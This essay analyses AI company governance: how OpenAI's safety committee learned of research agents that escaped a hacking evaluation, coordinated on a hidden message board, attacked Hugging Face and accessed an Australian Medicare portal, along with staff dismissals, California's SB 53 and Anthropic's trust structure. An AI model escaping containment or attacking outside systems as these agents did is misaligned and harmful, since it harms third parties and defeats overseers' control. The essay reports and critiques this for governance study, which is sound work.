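A reporting rule works only if staff recognise the events it covers. On 27 June the responders had the important facts and still thought the evaluation could continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so their activity may have seemed normal. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which might also explain why nobody was alarmed. If the rule had required staff to report any "containment failure", the responders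 could honestly have decided that there hadn't been one.

A reporting trigger is harder to explain away if it names specific facts, such as an agent holding administrator credentials or reaching the internet from an environment meant to have no internet access. The opening of a security incident would be another such fact, because staff have to record it anyway.

Before late May, even a well-worded trigger would have produced no report, because nobody had seen the agents' messages. OpenAI has software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it didn't run on the July evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have been valuable, but it would have come about two weeks after 27 June, by which time human responders had already found the message board.

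On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also writing severity-based triggers and clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve its restart. The published plan mentions security and safety staff and other response teams, but no requirement to inform the SSC.

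### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to Australia in September. Going by the months alone, OpenAI took 32 to 91 days to find out and another one to 60 days to tell Australia.

The early part of this delay resembles the Hugging Face case. If staff had noticed the access in June, they would have had another warning before the July attack. A quarterly report on 30 June would have contained nothing about the access, and the next one, on 30 September, would have come too late to affect when Australia heard about it.

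After August, though, OpenAI knew about the access and still had to decide when to tell a foreign government. Executives may have good reasons to wait, such as checking the facts, but they also have a motive to put off an embarrassing disclosure. Under a containment rule, the SSC would have heard in August and could have asked why OpenAI hadn't told Australia. The release rule might have helped too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a full briefing on the safety of its agents should have mentioned a break-in discovered the month before. It isn't clear when the committee learned of the break-in.

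### What the SSC knew about the Hugging Face attack

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was carrying out its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. The article appeared on 27 July, so if the statement is accurate, the SSC knew about the incident within a week of OpenAI discovering it. OpenAI has not said that the committee was involved in the decisions that came before the attack.

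OpenAI was vaguer in the August technical report. It wrote that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes" and described in general terms what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the SSC do. It gave no date for any report to either group and mentioned no request or decision by either, but it did write that the response teams reported regularly to "executive leadership".

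OpenAI has not disclosed what the SSC knew before 20 July. The committee had most likely never heard of the message board, since even the leaders handling the July response were unaware of it. It might have heard about the server crash, though directors rarely hear about crashes of internal servers. Not For Private Gain argues that the details OpenAI itself gave strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is a fair criticism of the company, but the directors could have foreseen the attack only if someone had told them about the earlier escapes.

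The SSC is also awkwardly placed to oversee one part of the investigation. A complete inquiry would cover why no report reached the committee or, if one did, how the committee responded, and either answer might reflect badly on its members. OpenAI limited the technical report to technical lessons and wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three safety researchers involved in the investigation had lost their jobs by early October.

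### The training pauses

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It had already halted many other research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet, and it then let them resume one by one.

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra, a model it was preparing for release, that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had been much slower to recognize the Hugging Face attack. With Astra, the staff who saw the results knew they had to report them because the framework defined the Critical level in advance.

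OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI writes that "we" made these decisions and names neither the SAG nor the SSC.

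OpenAI's own policy at least partly called for the pauses. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. If OpenAI followed its usual procedure, executives ordered the pauses on the SAG's advice and the SSC reviewed them. The SSC may just as well have demanded the pauses itself, but OpenAI doesn't say so in the announcement.

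Knowing who approved the restart would be at least as useful. In July the evaluations resumed before anyone in charge understood how the agents had been communicating. OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. Someone had to judge that those requirements were enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the SSC saw the evidence first.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

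On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later to a limited set of organisations, planned wider access within days, and reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of testers.

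Some of the published evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed this test around an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence about unforeseen escape routes, and a director would want to know who had looked for them.

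The SSC may have approved the release or merely not objected, depending on what its unpublished contract with the company requires. OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in *Path to Astra*. Kolter described two formal delays in court, but he testified in May, before the tests that caused alarm about Astra, so his testimony doesn't show what the committee did about this release. Paul Christiano joined the committee six days after the release.

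Any review also had no finished standard to apply. OpenAI had last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and had left the safeguards for Critical models to be written later, before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that Astra reached it before the safeguards were written, and that OpenAI was improvising its protections when it needed them. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* only in November, two months after the release.

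The missing standard weakened the directors' position, although OpenAI could reply that it delayed Astra, strengthened the protections and described them publicly, which is more than the old text required in detail. If a standard had been written a year earlier, the SSC could have checked management's evidence against it. Instead, in August 2026 the same management was choosing the safeguards, deciding how good they had to be and asking to release the model.

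OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 doesn't fill the gap. According to Not For Private Gain, it omits the older Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development at the Critical level and applies largely to models that outsiders use, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company. OpenAI risks penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, but the older one, which fits the Hugging Face incident much better, is mainly a voluntary promise.

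### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's annual developers' conference was a day away, so the timing was commercially inconvenient, which counts in favour of whoever made the decision.

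OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision publicly, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relayed a CNBC report. This suggests managers stopped the release themselves, perhaps before it reached the SSC for final review. The committee could still have influenced them, because executives who expect hard questions, or another delay while the committee waits for data, have a reason to withdraw a weak candidate early. Outsiders can't distinguish a committee that deters bad releases from one that management never had to consult.

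Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The research model behind the July attack never had to meet that bar. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers, but would not by itself have stopped staff from using it internally. OpenAI had also temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models that month over further security concerns. If the SSC hears about models mainly when they are close to release, it may never hear about a model that OpenAI uses only for research, or may hear about it only after the model has done damage.

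## Staff who go to directors directly: the OpenAI dismissals and California's reporting rule

The engineers who run a research model know what it does long before anyone prepares a release briefing, and a director could learn of a problem directly from one of them. Formal reports to directors go through executives, who sometimes have a reason to withhold bad news. A channel that bypasses executives works only if staff are willing to take the risk of using it.

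An employee needs to know who will read a report before making it, because reporting to the company's own lawyers is very different from reporting to an outside director. Anonymity helps, but in a team of ten the details of a concern can identify its author, so the channel also needs a rule against retaliation. Someone must also be required to reply. Otherwise, the employee can't tell whether the directors considered the concern and rejected it or never received it.

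### Sutskever's memo

Before OpenAI had a staff hotline, the best-known report to its directors came through a channel that Sutskever, himself a director, improvised in autumn 2023. According to Fortune, Toner testified that one starting point for Altman's removal was Sutskever confiding his concerns.

The outside directors asked Sutskever to put his evidence in writing. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that the resulting memo was 52 pages long, a figure from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said in the deposition that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had also written a separate memo about Brockman.

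According to Digitalic's *Processo Musk contro OpenAI, arriva il Dossier Sutskever*, Sutskever sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He testified that he used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The three outside directors got a large body of internal material that Altman hadn't selected, something they had lacked for years. It came from two people senior enough to know how the company worked, and the directors could discuss it without warning Altman.

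The other two directors, Altman and Brockman, had no chance to correct mistakes in it. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that some of his claims came second-hand from Murati and that he hadn't checked them with the people involved, because he believed her. A conventional inquiry would have checked them. Delaware law lets a board openly appoint a special committee with its own lawyers, but Altman and Brockman would have learned of the appointment, and the process was meant to be kept secret from them.

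The channel also depended on Sutskever's seat on the board. He knew the three outside directors and met them regularly, so he could judge whom to trust, while a junior researcher with the same screenshots would have had to guess. Employees also had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators in the later WilmerHale review, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The hotline came only with the review's result, in March 2024, so nobody could use it for the review.

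### The hotline and an earlier dismissal

OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that staff could use its hotline, the Integrity Line, to report concerns anonymously, including concerns about AI safety. It also said its employee handbook prohibited retaliation. In a follow-up letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one (Office of Senator Warren, 2024).

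OpenAI doesn't seem to have published those numbers. The number of reports that reached the board matters most for directors, because if managers decide which hotline reports to pass on, directors are relying on the same executives as they do for everything else.

Staff also had reasons to be wary of OpenAI's assurances. Until May 2024, departing employees could lose their vested shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. In spring 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that June that he had sent some directors a memo about weak security and received a formal warning for it, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that raising these concerns hadn't led to his departure.

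### The dismissals of 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

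All three had pushed OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and staff can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. A different design could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build such models.

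On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its report. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

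Greenblatt denies leaking confidential material to The Information, and the researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

The researchers say they were given different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. The executive had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive email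 by mistake in September and reported it within minutes.

### The letter to three oversight bodies

The following week, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a "Mission Advisory Council", which they said "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They published the letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to write clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. They didn't ask for their jobs back or for the SSC to review the dismissals.

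In the first of the letter's two passages about directors, the researchers write that Balesni carried on his cross-company work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* attributes such contacts to all three, but the researchers make that claim only about Balesni. His account to the *Journal* was narrower. He said he had discussed the proposal with one board member and one senior executive. Nobody has named the director or said whether that person sits on the SSC.

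If the conversation took place, it doesn't settle whether Balesni followed the rules. A single director can't give the company's approval for an employee's contacts with outsiders, and "discussion" may mean only that the director listened. But the director could at least confirm what Balesni said and whether anyone objected.

The second passage concerns a rumour about "a shared board-level memo". The researchers call it a mistaken assumption and write that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. The phrase suggests that someone accused them of passing on a paper meant for directors. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed that such a memo exists or that it played any part in the dismissals. Many companies would treat giving such a paper to an outsider as grounds for dismissal. Giving directors a memo about safety would be different, and much closer to what Sutskever did.

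OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly who sits on the Mission Advisory Council, what powers it has or whom it advises, and press reports on the letter use the name without explaining it. The name suggests that the council gives advice, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general doesn't mention it. The researchers evidently thought it had some responsibility for safety.

### OpenAI's reply

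OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. They wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange wouldn't lead to a resolution.

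They wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They described spirited and highly critical debates about safety as an everyday part of the company's work. They added that OpenAI would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes but couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

The research leaders also agreed with much of the letter. They wrote that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that keeping models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They said they had championed the three researchers' voices and were "deeply sad about this outcome".

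A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email itself, so it's unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it didn't link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. That conflicts with the reason Korbak says he was given.

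The researchers addressed their letter to the people who oversee or advise OpenAI's managers, but it was managers who replied. There is no sign that the SSC, the SAG or the Mission Advisory Council answered publicly. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a research leader had already sent staff a memo about the letter on 7 October, a day before it became public. The SSC may have answered privately or asked to see the investigation, and directors often have good reason to stay out of a public argument about named employees. But the SSC could have assured staff that somebody outside management had checked by sending a short note saying it had read the file.

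### Which account the evidence supports

OpenAI tolerated a lot of dissent. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, so signing it is unlikely to explain the three dismissals. The security team questioned other people in the same inquiry.

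The researchers, however, say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine its strongest charge, the further breach of trust. The three were also central to the work with outsiders that was most awkward for the company. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes Balesni as saying they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

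The researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the METR investigation while Korbak was working on it, so he could have broken a rule as the company interpreted it and still have acted in good faith. The public evidence doesn't show whether any breach was serious enough to justify dismissal, or whether OpenAI would have overlooked it in an employee who was less critical of the company.

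OpenAI Group's directors could find out, since each of them can normally demand the investigation file, privileged or not.

The dismissals can discourage other employees, whichever side's account is right. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. An employee considering calling a director knows that Balesni says he lost his job after doing so, even though he kept his managers informed. The blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI can't repair this by agreeing with the letter, because it would say it agreed in any case, and that clear rules on outside contacts would be an early test. OpenAI also needs a rule on disappearing messages. Its chief scientist used them to reach directors in 2023, and Balesni and Korbak say its leaders cited them as a reason for dismissal in 2026.

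### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

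Every large developer must have a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports by "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act, for example by breaking its own published safety framework. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

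The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. It needs something like a hotline with case numbers to update people who report anonymously.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The requirement doesn't apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The text refers to directors in general, so a director like Bret Taylor, who wasn't on the SSC when OpenAI last listed its members in full, should receive the reports without asking.

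The Act doesn't specify who must compile the quarterly material. It requires the company to share the "disclosures and responses" themselves, so a director who gets only a one-page summary has a good argument for seeing the originals. At OpenAI, the material presumably has to go to the directors of OpenAI Group, so Kolter would get it only through his right to that company's board papers, and Christiano might not get it at all.

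The Act also forbids retaliation against covered employees who report these dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report.

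### What the Act would and would not have changed

Even if the Act had been in force in 2023, it would mostly not have covered Sutskever's memo. His main charge was that Altman lied to and manipulated his executives, and a court might not see a specific catastrophic danger in that. Still, the Act's exception for accused officers would have sent the reports to a group similar to the one that received the memo. Because Altman and Brockman were both accused, the reports would have gone to the outside directors and any other officers, perhaps including Murati, the source of the screenshots.

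The 2026 researchers were probably covered employees, given their work. If one of them had reported the risk from unreadable models through the anonymous process, OpenAI would have had to share the report with its directors within a quarter, except any director accused in it, and send the researcher monthly updates. But a worry about where research is heading might not count as a "specific and substantial danger". Few people at OpenAI were arguing the point as strongly as these three, so anyone reading the report might well have guessed who wrote it.

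The Act offers much less protection for the contacts OpenAI objected to. Its list of protected recipients doesn't include METR, Greenblatt, journalists or other AI companies. It is less clear whether the Act covers Balesni's talk with a board member, because the list doesn't explicitly mention directors. He could argue that a director of his employer has authority over him, but that argument is weaker if the director sits only on the Foundation's board.

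In court, the researchers would have to identify a protected report, such as a warning to a manager about a particular model, and link it to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence of the further breach of trust. This requirement might be the Act's biggest practical effect on such a dispute.

The quarterly deadline could leave directors waiting almost three months in an emergency. The on-call staff who found the agents' message board in June also may not have been covered employees, depending on whether responding to alarms counts as addressing the risk of a critical safety incident.

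The state gets faster notice than directors do. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could cover a research model that never reaches customers. The Act doesn't require a company to tell its board when it makes any of these reports.

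The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any from the Hugging Face attack. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The July agents escaped during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue over whether they used deception and what the test was designed to provoke. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, based on the day it connected its agents to the attack. The Act exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a director who wants to know whether OpenAI filed one has to ask the company.

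## Anthropic: a two-member board committee and a trust that elects directors

Anthropic has put two outside directors in charge of overseeing safety, and trustees outside the company choose most of its board. This design relies more on having the right directors than OpenAI's does, where the safety committee has a contractual right to hold back a release. Anthropic's design therefore works only if those directors, and the trustees who pick them, find out what is happening inside the company.

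Anthropic described the structure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering and became one of the listed companies worth more than $1 trillion.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The company's five classes of common stock differ mainly in how much say they give holders over those seats.

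| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the other three directors |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share, 49.9 percent in total |
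| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Each founder still with the company gets one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore choose three directors. Two founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, are on the board. Daniela Amodei is the company's president and chairs the board. The lead independent director is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

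When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors appointed by the Trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others (the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

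For at least four months, then, the Trust's directors couldn't win a contested vote by themselves. The prospectus gives the Trust a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which means seats, filled or not. Outside investors couldn't have taken the Trust's majority away, but the trustees temporarily gave it up by leaving a seat vacant.

### The safety and risk committee

Narasimhan and Liddell, the two members of the safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, are both outside directors from the Trust's side of the board. This makes the committee more independent of management than the board as a whole. Neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan is a physician who runs a drug company, so he knows an industry in which companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a product. Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in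 the White House. Their committee would need more help from staff or hired advisers to recognize a badly designed model test than OpenAI's, which has two machine learning specialists.

Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of a committee's members must be present for it to act, so both members of this two-person committee must attend unless the board lowers the requirement to one. The committee can't decide anything if they disagree, and if one of them leaves, only one director is left who knows about past incidents.

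The board's small size weakens this criticism. In early October the board had only four outside directors, and two of them were on the committee. The other two, Hastings and Razavi, were the directors who might have lacked information.

How much the committee learns depends on its charter, the document in which a board sets out a committee's duties. The relevant clauses are those on whether members may hire their own advisers and question staff without an executive in the room, how often they must report to the board, and whether other directors may attend meetings or read the committee's papers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus, and no committee charter is among them. This is little evidence that the committee lacks a charter, since companies usually publish charters on their investor websites.

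Nasdaq requires written charters for audit and compensation committees. A safety committee is voluntary, so Anthropic's board can decide how much access to give it. If the charter doesn't mention the committee's papers, Delaware law would let Hastings or Razavi demand them, but they would need to know what to ask for.

An executive may also have a say in who oversees safety. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust, which is meant to be independent of management, elects a majority of the board. Controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee. Reuters reported from the filing that Anthropic uses this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. On most boards, the nominating committee recommends who serves on the other committees. If Anthropic's does the same, she helps choose the directors who check management's safety work.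 Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

### What the Trust can do and what it hears

The Trust's clearest power is to elect and remove directors. In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also finds no direct power to do this in the prospectus. But the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Trust could elect a majority willing to do so.

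The *Wall Street Journal* wrote in October, in an article available in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that the Trust can also block important decisions. It probably does this through the directors. The pre-listing certificate required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. As loops reads it, the notice gives the Trust time to stop the action through its directors.

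This reporting trigger has a defined event and a named recipient. It applies when a model is handed over, but not when a model is released to customers or escapes from a test.

Otherwise the trustees' access seems to rest more on custom. In August 2026, an unnamed person told Weinberg, a reporter for The Information, that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. The Trust reportedly also gets regular safety briefings and can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, the trustees may hear about as much as a director who isn't on the safety committee. But trustees who attend by invitation can stop being invited, and because they aren't directors, they lack a director's legal right to inspect records.

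The Trust has other ways to get information. It owns stock, so it could presumably demand the minutes of board meetings as any stockholder can. It might also claim a right to what its directors know. In *Kalisman*, the 2013 case on what a board may withhold from a director, the judge noted that when a director openly sits as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information. Directors elected by the Trust may not count as its representatives, since Anthropic stresses that they owe their duties to the company. The threat of removal probably matters more, because a director who withheld information from the trustees would still need their support to stay on the board.

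It is also unclear what the trustees would make of the information. In October they were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was vacant. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees' backgrounds support his judgment.

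Trustees get no shares and, according to Weinberg, are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The vacancy arose in August when one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There's no sign that he did anything wrong as a trustee. But even though trustees can't hold shares, one who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives.

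Much of this was not public until October. Three weeks before the filing, *loops* called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which is now exhibit 99.1 to the prospectus. A founder agreement is exhibit 99.2. *loops* also suggested that a separate voting agreement might bind the Trust in its choice of directors. Such terms would normally be in a stockholders' agreement or an investors' rights agreement, and the exhibits include both.

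### How the founders could end the Trust

Critics had suspected for years that stockholders could get rid of the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on undisclosed terms. The lawyers who designed the Trust, which they called "a kind of modest experiment", had explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this would take a supermajority of stockholders, and that the threshold would rise over time as the technology became more powerful.

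The terms at the listing are different. According to NPR, dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the stockholders with voting rights. Any one co-founder can therefore block its dissolution, and outside investors can't abolish it on their own, however many shares they buy. The Trust has less protection against the founders themselves. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a powerful model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

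Tallarita and Mowshowitz both assume that the founders would need the employees' support. This suggests that Founder LLC's 50.1 percent doesn't count in the vote, because otherwise the seven founders would always win and the second condition would be pointless. So the employees' votes may decide the outcome. Their stock is worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Many joined because they cared about safety, but they also have a lot of money that depends on the next release. Under a rule described by Rijo, anyone who leaves for a competitor loses their special voting stock.

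The possibility of abolition could itself weaken the Trust, because trustees who know that the founders could start the process may avoid a confrontation. I expect this to matter most when the founders agree among themselves, and they have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that its founders are the most likely to protect its purpose. Its draft prospectus called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company wants insulation from investors who might object to a costly delay, and warns them that its decisions may hurt the share price. It also wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". OpenAI's 2023 crisis lends this argument some support, and if nobody could ever overrule the Trust, a mistake by its five part-time trustees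 would be permanent.

When the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company that autumn, Dario Amodei replied with a list of choices that included delaying the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices cost Anthropic a lot. They show that the founders have been willing to give up revenue for safety. But we can't tell from them what would happen if the trustees wanted a delay and the founders didn't, which is the situation the Trust exists to handle.

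### What the Responsible Scaling Policy sends upward

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for leaving release decisions to the board. Anthropic's rules for releases are in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023.

Version 2, from October 2024, gave those decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If they decided to go ahead with a model that had needed a full assessment, they had to inform the board and the Trust first. They also had to send the whole board and the trustees the original capability report and any comments from inside and outside the company. As written, the policy gave Anthropic's directors better information than OpenAI's directors get. But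 neither the board nor the Trust had a vote on the decision, and the policy set no minimum time between the notice and the release.

Version 2 also let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to update the board regularly on substantial cases. Complaints about the officer's own conduct were to go to one or more directors. Co-founder Jared Kaplan became the officer in October 2024. Because the officer was one of the two people who approved releases, a complaint that Anthropic had released a model too early would have gone to someone who had approved the release, unless it counted as a complaint about the officer's own conduct. That might have depended on how the employee worded it. California's SB 53 has since added a second route to directors.

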